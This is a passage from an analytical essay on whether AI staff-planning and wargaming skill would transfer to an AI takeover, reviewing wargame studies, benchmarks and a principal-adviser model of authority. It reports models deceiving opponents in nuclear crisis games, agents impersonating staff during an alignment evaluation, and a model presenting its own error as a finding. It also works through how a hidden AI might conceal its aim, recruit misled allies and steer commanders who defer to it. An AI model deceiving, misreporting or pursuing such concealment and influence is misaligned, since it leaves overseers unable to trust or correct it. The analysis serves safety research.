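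Nobody has published a more modest test either. In one such test, experienced theatre planners and a current AI system could write complete plans from the same raw documents, and other planners could judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team takes a week or more to write a mission analysis, which helps to explain why they did not include any human-written ones. A longer trial could follow both plans for months as the situation changed, and see whether the planners or the AI first noticed that their plan no longer fitted. It could also require the AI to ask other sections for missing information, as a staff officer has to. In the tests so far, people set the problem and chose the material before the AI began.

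## How does AI perform against a thinking opponent in wargames?

A plan that works in bad weather can still fail against an enemy who reacts to it. In the relief example, placing a repair crew near the unstable slope kept the convoy on time, because the crew's position did not affect whether the slope gave way. An opponent who saw the crew could block the other road and make the convoy miss its deadline. The headquarters would have to either predict which road the opponent would choose or hide the crew so that the opponent could only guess which road it covered.

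Staff trials without a live opponent, such as the Air Force's, don't measure these skills. A takeover would need them because people would try to stop it, but ordinary military plans need them too. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean design for planning software that bases the friendly plan on the enemy's likely courses of action, so a wrong forecast can ruin the rest of the plan. The paper also notes that public evaluations of complete systems of this kind are scarce.

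Some tests look like wargames but have no opponent who can react. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a ten-round contest between two invented countries, only one of them nuclear-armed. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds, and each of nine models chose only the final move. The rules made retaliation impossible, and a nuclear launch won the game. A test like this can show what a model tends to recommend, but not how well it responds to an opponent's moves.

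### From Diplomacy to nuclear crises

In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so they can easily break their promises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites a 2021 program that played a version without negotiation at a superhuman level. In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human level in a version with negotiation by combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning.

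Many later experiments have used general-purpose language models with no separate strategy system. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from such models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents exploited them.

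Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then moved to simulated nuclear crises. He used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with far more warheads and the other with a much larger army. Each turn had three stages:

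1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own judgement and the opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It announced an intended action, called a signal, and privately chose an actual one, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option between −95 and 1,000 to measure escalation, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident, in which the software replaced the chosen move with a more extreme one. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

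The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. The win counts below exclude the three games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions within 50 points of the signal | Forecasts within 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 51% |

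Twelve games per model are too few to rank the models reliably. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

### Deception and prediction

Payne concludes that the models tried to deceive without being told to. The best evidence is that Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when little was at stake, but in the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. The written reasoning also contains plans to mislead. After one accident, Claude noted that the opponent didn't know it was accidental and that the accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

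The game's design exaggerates some of this. Payne counts an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal, but the options are much closer together at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A model that signals border incursions (50) and launches all-out conventional war (100) counts as honest, but one that signals a tactical nuclear strike (450) and chooses the next option up, a nuclear attack on a homeland base (575), does not. Some of Claude's apparent honesty at low stakes may come from this scoring.

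Each side saw the other's signal only after the turn had ended, so a false signal could build or damage a reputation but couldn't mislead the opponent about the move in progress. Payne's briefing also described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, so the models did not invent their characters entirely on their own. The games are good evidence that these models can reason about deceiving an opponent, but weaker evidence that they would do so without such a prompt.

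The 50-point margin also makes the forecasts look better, at least while a game stays conventional. Cases in which an opponent changed its behaviour are more revealing. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

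These models could extrapolate from an opponent's past behaviour, but often failed to predict when desperation would change it. Human leaders make the same mistake. It is a serious mistake for any planner, because an opponent about to lose everything has the strongest reason to do something new.

### Why the games escalated

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a tactical nuclear strike on the scale. Some of these games may have involved no strike, because threats to destroy cities score higher than a tactical strike. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides used nuclear signalling, a milder behaviour, in the same percentage of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated lesser moves by GPT-5.2 to all-out war twice. Jacobs,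 in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly attributes the accidents to the models, but Payne's software generated them at random.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules help to explain this. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that held back while its opponent escalated therefore lost ground automatically. The result counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. In one scenario, the models were also told that success required "decisive nuclear action". The scoring system had already made holding back a losing strategy, though Payne presents GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines as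 a lesson about the dangers of restraint.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They gave AI players a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs, so the analysts can't say whether the goal, the freedom to write moves or something else explains the difference from Payne's games. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the goals and the format of the moves.

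Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach a training set. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why League and Dawson's players became so much more aggressive when only their instructions changed.

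*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that in other simulations nuclear use usually remained limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Payne's games, by contrast, always had a winner, decided if necessary by the final balance of territory.

The way researchers count also matters. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models about 76 crises as single questions. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%, which sounds far calmer than 95%. But Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and each turn involved two decisions. If every decision had an independent 8% chance of being nuclear, the chance of at least one in 32 decisions would be:

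1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 0.93, or 93%

Decisions in a real crisis aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model can look restrained in a single answer and still make a nuclear threat in most long games.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. A staff that asks such a model once may therefore get advice that the model would not repeat. Some unpredictability can help against an opponent, as with the hidden repair crew, but only if the planner controls it.

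### Comparisons with human players

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show how the models compare with people. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *WGSR-Bench*, drew on a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded games, played by tens of thousands of people and over 1,000 AI programs. They turned situations from these games into about 1,200 questions on three skills:

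- situation awareness, such as identifying units and judging which side has the advantage
- opponent modelling, including how an adversary weighs risk and reward
- policy generation, meaning the choice of a strategy, including deceptive ones

About 150 volunteers, from beginners to military instructors and national-level players, provided the human comparison. People scored 79.9 out of 100 on situation awareness. The best of the four models, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2, and the weakest scored 26.4.

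Doubao-v1 scored 71.3 at judging where units stood in relation to one another, not far behind people's 80.1. At assessing the situation as a whole, it scored only 29.2, while people scored 85.9. Its main difficulty in this test was therefore working out what the positions meant. Poor spatial understanding, which an army brigade has complained of in language models, would not explain most of the gap between the model and people.

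The models date from 2025 or earlier and had to interpret images of the battlefield, so newer ones would probably score higher. The questions also came from recorded games, in which the opponent had already moved. A model that can identify a cautious opponent from a recording could still be fooled by a live one pretending to be cautious.

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) reports a small test against live people, though in a fast video game rather than a military wargame. Three kinds of AI team each played 90 rounds against human teams. The most successful used a language model to plan and a separately trained program to carry out the plan, and it won 25.6% of its rounds. A team that followed hand-written rules won 13.3%, and one that used only the trained program won 1.1%. Adding the language model planner greatly improved the trained program's results, but people still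 won most of the rounds.

### Choices under legal limits

An opponent can also exploit the limits on what a planner may do, for example by placing weapons next to a hospital. WARBENCH, the test drawn from wars since 1945, includes such dilemmas. Li and colleagues scored whether each recommendation was lawful and, separately, whether the model mentioned the relevant legal rules. The leading commercial models mostly recommended lawful actions. Small models suited to battlefield hardware recommended unlawful ones in nearly 70% of cases at worst, and compressing models to fit such hardware made their decisions worse.

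Li and colleagues also removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, or added contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. Performance fell sharply as they removed more information. Asking models to reason in writing before answering reduced legal violations. But no opponent chose which information to hide. A real enemy would try to hide the most important facts, so an enemy hiding 20% of the information could do more harm than losing 20% at random.

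*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models' choices changed over the course of a conflict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 made decisions for countries in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three attacked civilian targets. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also scored the civilian casualties that the models were willing to accept. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, a change that a test of only the opening move would have missed.

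These results measure what models choose to do, not how well they plan. An excellent strategist may refuse to attack a hospital because it is following a rule, and a model that attacks one may just be careless. Both choices and planning skill matter for a takeover, since a misaligned system might not keep to the limits its developers trained into it.

### The "strategic doctrine" models

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) makes the most ambitious performance claims. It describes one model that writes long-term strategic plans and another that runs wargames. A panel of 47 senior strategists, from colonels to four-star officers, rated the plans 8.42 out of 10 on average. The system reportedly won 62.3% of comparisons with human-written plans and predicted world events a year ahead with 73% accuracy, compared with 68% for experts.

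Imanov and colleagues say that they interviewed 47 senior strategists to decide what the system should do, and that 47 senior strategists annotated the 2,847 historical plans used to train it. If the same people also judged the system's plans, they had helped to define and teach the style of planning they were scoring. High scores would then show that the model had learned the panel's preferences, which may not be the same as learning to defeat an enemy.

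The training figures are also odd. The planning model reportedly learned from a collection of 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) but processed 2.048 trillion during its main training. That would mean going through the collection about 1,000 times, which makes memorisation more likely. The collection includes histories of major wars since 1914, so a good answer about a historical campaign may come more from memory than from strategic reasoning. It would be fairer to test the system's plans and officers' plans against the same live opponents in new scenarios.

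### Automating the wargamers' work

AI is also taking over some of the work of designing and running wargames. GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, pairs language models with physics-based simulation, much as Thunderforge does.

Panda and Reddie expect language models to be most useful for helping people run, play and analyse wargames. Between rounds, the organisers have to read every team's orders and quickly write the next part of the story. A model could draft it, prepare answers to questions players might ask, and check the scenario for contradictions before the game starts. During play, it could help a team think through the enemy's likely replies or help umpires judge an unusual move. Afterwards, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for places where players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. Panda and Reddie would leave the decisions in the game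 to people, because they see wargames as a way to study human judgement.

Imanov and colleagues report that their wargaming model can make more than 200 umpiring decisions an hour, compared with 15 to 20 for a person. Faster umpiring would let a staff test a plan many more times. But League and Dawson warn that repetition can't remove a model's bias, just as extra simulation runs can't correct a wrong figure in the database. The problem is worse if one model plays both sides and acts as umpire, because a mistaken assumption about how armies behave could go unchallenged throughout the game.

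### From games to real strategy

All of these games are simpler than a real conflict. Payne's models chose from 30 known options, but a real opponent isn't limited to a list. His longest games lasted 40 turns, while a campaign can last for years. The game also gave each model a country, an arsenal and forces that carried out its orders, apart from occasional accidents, so no model had to find money or persuade a general to obey.

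No one in these wargames stood to lose anything, either. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, suggests that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Human players also know they are in a game, but they bring experience of loss and responsibility to it.

Familiar history can make a model look more capable than it is. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A player who noticed this pattern could prepare for the invasion years in advance. League and Dawson suggest changing historical scenarios a little at a time to find the point where a model stops repeating history and starts responding to the game.

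The choice of opponent affects the results as much as the rules do. Cicero did well against people, but the only two opponents Claude faced when it won all of Payne's games without deadlines were other models. Once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt, although they saw its recent signals and actions every turn. An experienced human player might have spotted the pattern within a few turns and stopped trusting the signals.

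A single game can expose a weakness that planners have overlooked. In 1983 the US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its participants and helped to move US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. It was valuable because it showed experienced people how their assumptions could lead to disaster. Showing that an AI system can outplan such people, however, would take many games against them, including some in which they had time to study how it plays.

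## How much of a staff planner's skill would carry over to a takeover?

An AI system that beat experienced officers in every wargame would have won with forces that the game's designers gave it. Staff planners also start with much that other people provide. A system attempting a takeover would have to obtain these things or do without them, while hiding its aim.

| What a plan needs | Staff planner | System attempting a takeover |
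|---|---|---|
| Aim | A mission from a higher headquarters | Its own aim, which it must turn into objectives |
| Forces | Assigned units that obey orders | None at first |
| Intelligence | An intelligence section and reports from other headquarters | Public information and whatever its work lets it see |
| Doctrine | Manuals and records of past operations | No tested methods |
| Lawful standing | A recognised right to ask other offices for help | None, so an open request could expose it |
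| Checking | Colleagues who look for errors | Perhaps copies of itself, which may share its errors |

The more a planning skill relies on what a headquarters provides, the less well it would carry over to a takeover. The relief planner's calculation, 1,200 vehicles divided by 60 an hour, was useful because someone had measured the road and the drivers would follow the order. Without those people, the calculation would still be correct, but the planner couldn't use it to move any vehicles.

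### Sequencing, allocation and contingency plans

Sequencing, or working out which steps must come before others, carries over well because it depends more on the structure of a problem than on its subject. A planner who confirms that a road is passable before sending vehicles down it will look for similar dependencies in any long project. Allocating scarce resources and preparing alternatives in case a step fails carry over for the same reason. Anticipating reactions seems to carry over too, since the staff wargame's cycle of action, reaction and counteraction suits any contest with an opponent.

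These skills would still lose some of their value in a takeover. A headquarters usually keeps a reserve for its contingency plans, and it can ask subordinate units whether a plan is realistic. A system with few resources would have little to hold in reserve, and it could not show its plan to the people who knew whether it would work.

### Intelligence and deception

Intelligence assessment carries over in part, because weighing conflicting reports and separating facts from assumptions are useful in any contest. But a division's intelligence section studies a known enemy and can send a patrol to learn more. A hidden AI system would mostly need to know what its own developers suspected, and each attempt to find out might make them more suspicious.

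Deception planning has a similar limit. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies convinced German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans already knew that the Allies meant to invade, so the deception only had to hide the place and the time. A misaligned AI would have to hide that there was a conflict at all, probably for much longer. Suppose that the risk of discovery is 2% a month and that each month is independent of the others. The chance of staying hidden is then:

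0.98^3 ≈ 94% over three months

0.98^60 ≈ 30% over five years

The 2% figure is hypothetical, but any steady risk accumulates this way. A staff's ability to surprise an enemy once does not show that it could keep a secret for years.

### Resources, allies and aims

Staff work gives planners little practice in acquiring resources from nothing. A logistics officer who needs another 400,000 gallons of fuel asks a higher headquarters, whose job includes supplying it. Staff officers spend much of their time persuading people, but those people serve the same side and usually have orders to cooperate. A system attempting a takeover would need help from people with no duty to give it, and might have to mislead them about what they were helping.

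Setting the aim would take skill, even though a misaligned AI has aims by definition. An aim such as "more influence" is too vague to plan for, so the system would have to decide what would count as success and how much risk the aim was worth. Planners at a combatant command get some practice at this, but planners in a division get very little.

### Research on transfer between fields

Psychologists who study expertise have mostly found that skill in one field helps less in another than people expect. In the classic example, Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), chess masters who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could reconstruct far more of it than beginners. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters' advantage almost disappeared. The masters had learned to recognise patterns that occur in real games, but their memories were not better in general.

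Gick and Holyoak asked people, in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and later experiments, how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one in ten people found it unaided. Other participants first read about a general who had to capture a fortress whose roads were mined so that only small groups could pass safely. The general sent small groups along all the roads at once. About three in ten of these readers then solved the medical problem without a hint, and about three-quarters did once they were told to use the story.

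The structure of a military plan can therefore help with an unrelated problem, but people often fail to notice that it applies. These results support the view that skill in sequencing and allocation carries over, because both depend on structure. They also suggest that skill in anticipating reactions carries over less well than it first appears. An intelligence officer who plays the enemy convincingly relies on years of learning how armies fight, much as a chess master relies on familiar positions, and may have little idea how a regulator or a company's board would respond to a crisis.

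### Friction

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties, such as bad weather, exhaustion and misunderstood orders, that make real war harder than war on paper. Military critics of AI planning use the idea against software that treats a battle as a calculation. Gallitelli argues that friction is completely absent from the measures used to score plans in COA-GPT. The tool adds 10 points when friendly forces destroy an enemy unit or take key terrain, and subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. It also counts each side's casualties.

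Suppose that one plan destroys five enemy units and loses two of its own, while another goes round the enemy and takes a single crossing without loss:

(5 × 10) − (2 × 10) = 30 points

1 × 10 = 10 points

The first plan scores higher even if taking the crossing would have ended the battle sooner. Gallitelli compares this to the body count in Vietnam. American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured the Viet Cong's determination.

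Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel, tried to include such things in an equation for combat power:

combat power = force strength × circumstances × combat effectiveness

Circumstances include terrain and weather, and combat effectiveness covers leadership, morale and other qualities that make one force fight better than another of the same size. If two sides are otherwise equal, a combat effectiveness of 1.2 gives one of them 20% more combat power. But Dupuy's method calculates that number by comparing the result of a battle with the result predicted from the other factors, so it can't produce one for a force that has never fought.

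Military analysts have many past battles to work from, and Gallitelli cites a database of 752 fought between 1904 and 1991. An AI system planning a takeover would have no earlier AI takeovers to study. It could read about human coups and revolutions, but the people in them faced different opponents and had bodies, nationalities and friends.

Gallitelli's criticism applies more strongly to COA-GPT's scoring than to AI planning in general. Designers could add random delays and false reports to the simulation, and human staffs also make plans that ignore friction. Friction would also affect the people resisting a takeover, but it would probably do more harm to a system hiding its aim. That system may be stopped if a mistake reveals what it is doing, whereas a headquarters that loses a convoy can report the loss and ask for another.

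Planners also handle friction better if they learn from what goes wrong, and recent tests of whether AI can do this give mixed results. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. Three months later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Neither game includes people who would switch off the player if they understood its strategy.

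### Why human limits may not bind a general model

Research on transfer concerns people, who have time to become expert in only a few fields. A general-purpose model learns from text about warfare, business, politics, crime and much else, so it may have learned how to recruit allies from accounts of people who did it. On this view, the limits of staff work as training don't matter much, because a model that plans well for a headquarters might have learned the missing skills from other text.

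A model may also match a human skill by doing research that people don't have time for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, accepts that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but argues that forecasters often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take the writer a week, and one agent read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If the same applies to intelligence assessment, a system could make up for weaker judgement by reading far more than any staff could.

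The argument shows only that a general model could have the missing skills. Because skills vary widely within one system, each missing skill needs its own evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed by themselves at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a form of artificial general intelligence, but his definition covers intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer and explicitly excludes dealing with other people, which is a large part of the missing skills.

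### Forecasting

The best evidence is on forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests on questions such as the price of oil or whether a government will pass a law. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months.

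Metaculus also compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots to a team doesn't help if most of them are worse.

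The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate test against superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It also argues that a system that bases its forecasts on market prices will change them when the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to news.

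These results suggest that AI can now do part of what an intelligence section does. But a takeover would require an AI to forecast how people would respond to its own moves, including people who had begun to suspect it. Forecasting the price of oil doesn't measure that skill, because the price doesn't react to a forecaster's attempts to deceive people.

### Judgement in open-ended work

AI does less well when the task is unclear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met 65% of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to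 turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low an output limit, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A planner who made the same mistake might set a radio to the wrong frequency and conclude that the enemy had stopped transmitting. In a headquarters, a colleague would probably ask whether the radio was set correctly, but a system working alone and in secret would have to catch the error itself.

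Hong (2026) published the next round on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of general capability.

Setting the direction of research is the closest task in this evidence to setting an aim. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which people chose broad themes and AI agents chose the hypotheses and methods. The agents published 936 studies. Their work scored higher than recent human papers for rigour but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of it introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that agents trying to invent a training technique achieved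 at most 15% of the gains from a technique that human researchers had recently devised.

A takeover might not need many new methods, since old ones can work against an unprepared opponent. But the system would at least have to recognise for itself when its objective had stopped making sense, because nobody would send it a new mission.

### Money, persuasion and concealment

AI systems have begun to show that they can earn money. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from a best result of 2.5% when the index began. Anthropic has since improved on that system. A human freelancer who failed five clients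 in six would soon run out of work, but an AI system could choose the kinds of work it did well.

A developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. That is nearly 16 doublings. Someone who staked everything on 16 even bets in a row would win them all by luck about once in 65,000 attempts. The result was the sixth best in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case among a large number of traders. Another AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September, which is probably closer to the return to expect from such a system. In both cases people owned the accounts and could legally keep the winnings.

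Experiments on persuasion are relevant to whether an AI could recruit allies. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the comparisons that showed a difference. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

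Both experiments measured opinions after a short conversation. Persuading someone to risk losing their job or going to prison over many months is much harder, and an ally who discovers that a claim was false may become a witness. The studies are good evidence that AI can change strangers' opinions but weak evidence that it can keep people committed to a conspiracy. They also provide little evidence about the influence an AI adviser might gain over a commander who consults it every day.

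There is least evidence for long concealment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents in October 2026 in which AI agents probed the group's website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's alignment evaluation. Epoch AI found out and published a report, so the incidents are evidence only of brief deception. The same page reports that Americans correctly identify images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Convincing false evidence would help a system hide, but the system would also have to keep its story consistent across everything people could later compare.

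### Weak planners may come first

The missing skills may improve faster than planning does. Some writers in online discussions of AI takeover suggest that language model agents are especially weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. Good plans might also take them more computing time than other work does. The first systems able to threaten people could then be comparatively poor planners that plan less than a human would in the same position. They would be dangerous for other reasons, such as their skill at hacking or the number of copies.

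Weaker AI systems will arrive before any that could plan a takeover well, and if one of them is misaligned, it may try anyway. A poor planner might act too early and fail where people could see it, which would warn them. It might also do great damage in failing, or succeed because nobody had prepared for it.

The gap in planning may not last long. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Those tasks are far shorter than a campaign, but they require an agent to keep working towards a goal after some of its steps have failed. While the gap lasts, a test of staff planning could miss the systems that matter most, because a model could do badly on a mission analysis and still be dangerous.

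## What can a planner achieve without command over forces?

Nobody carries out a plan until someone with authority orders it, so the drivers in the relief example stay where they are until the commander approves. On this view, an AI system that only gives advice has no power of its own, because the people it advises can always say no.

Military staff formally only advise, but a commander who accepts almost every recommendation has in practice left most decisions to them. The staff's power depends on how often the commander knows enough to disagree.

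### Formal and real authority

Two economists, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They wrote mainly about companies, where senior managers often approve a division's projects without knowing enough to judge them. With a commander in place of the senior manager and an adviser in place of the division, their model works like this:

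1. Several courses of action look equally good at first. Some would turn out badly, so neither person wants to choose at random.
2. The commander studies the options and learns which is best with probability E. The adviser, working separately, does so with probability e.
3. A commander who has learned the answer acts on it, whatever the adviser recommends.
4. If only the adviser has learned the answer, the commander accepts the recommendation, because a guess would probably be worse.
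5. If neither has learned it, the commander does nothing.

The adviser's choice therefore prevails when the adviser knows the answer and the commander doesn't:

chance that the adviser's choice prevails = (1 − E) × e

Suppose an AI system always works out the options (e = 1). If the commander independently understands 30% of the decisions, the system's choice prevails in 70% of them. If the workload grows and the commander can independently understand only 5%, the system's choice prevails in 95%, even though the commander still has the same right to refuse.

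An adviser whose choices prevail may do no harm, since the choices may be good ones. In the simplest version of the model, only two options are worth considering, and α is the chance that the commander and the adviser prefer the same one. The chance that the adviser gets its way with an option that does not suit the commander is then:

(1 − E) × e × (1 − α)

With e = 1, this gives:

| Chance that the adviser's choice suits the commander (α) | Risk if E = 0.30 | Risk if E = 0.05 |
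|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.95% |
| 0.90 | 7% | 9.5% |
| 0.50 | 35% | 47.5% |

Cutting the commander's own understanding from 30% to 5% raises the risk by just over a third, whatever the value of α. Lowering α from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the risk by ten. A busy commander with a loyal and competent staff is therefore fairly safe.

A misaligned AI system is harder to judge, because α can vary between decisions. Suppose it recommends exactly what the commander would want in 99 decisions, and in the hundredth recommends something that serves only its own aim. Its average α is 0.99, and the commander has seen 99 good recommendations in a row. If E is 0.05, the harmful recommendation still has a 95% chance of approval.

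### Why a better adviser gets less checking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the commander decides how much effort to put into studying the options. The better the adviser, the less the commander gains from that effort. To put numbers on this, suppose that the best option is worth 1 to the commander, an unsuitable one is worth nothing, and studying the options costs E²/2. The commander then does best by choosing:

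E = 1 − αe

If an adviser with α = 0.9 finds an answer half the time, the commander sets E at 0.55, and the adviser's choice prevails in 22.5% of decisions. If the adviser always finds an answer, the commander cuts E to 0.10, and the adviser's choice prevails in 90% of decisions, so doubling how often the adviser finds an answer quadruples how often its choice prevails.

This raises the commander's expected result from 0.60 to about 0.91, after subtracting the effort of checking, even though it also raises the chance of an unsuitable choice from 2.25% to 9%. So commanders who defer to a capable AI planner need not be lazy or gullible, but they do rely on their estimate of α. If the commander believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, the expected result falls to about 0.55, which is worse than with the less capable adviser.

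Aghion and Tirole identify several circumstances that give subordinates more real authority, including overload and urgency. An overloaded superior has too many subordinates to study each one's proposals. When time is short, a superior who can investigate only after seeing the proposal will stop sooner, and may not check at all if they trust the subordinate enough. Their example is outside examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished and then usually have to accept it. A commander who first sees a plan at the final briefing, 16 hours before the operation is due to start, is in much the same position.

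In the model, close checking also discourages human advisers, because an adviser who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good options. This probably applies less to AI. Planning software would run the same analysis however often the commander rejected its results, so a headquarters could check it closely without reducing the quality of its analysis.

### Where the model may fail

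The calculation assumes that the commander learns about the options independently. In a real headquarters, much of what a commander knows comes from the staff's briefings and running estimates. If one AI system writes the estimates and recommends the course of action, it influences E as well as e.

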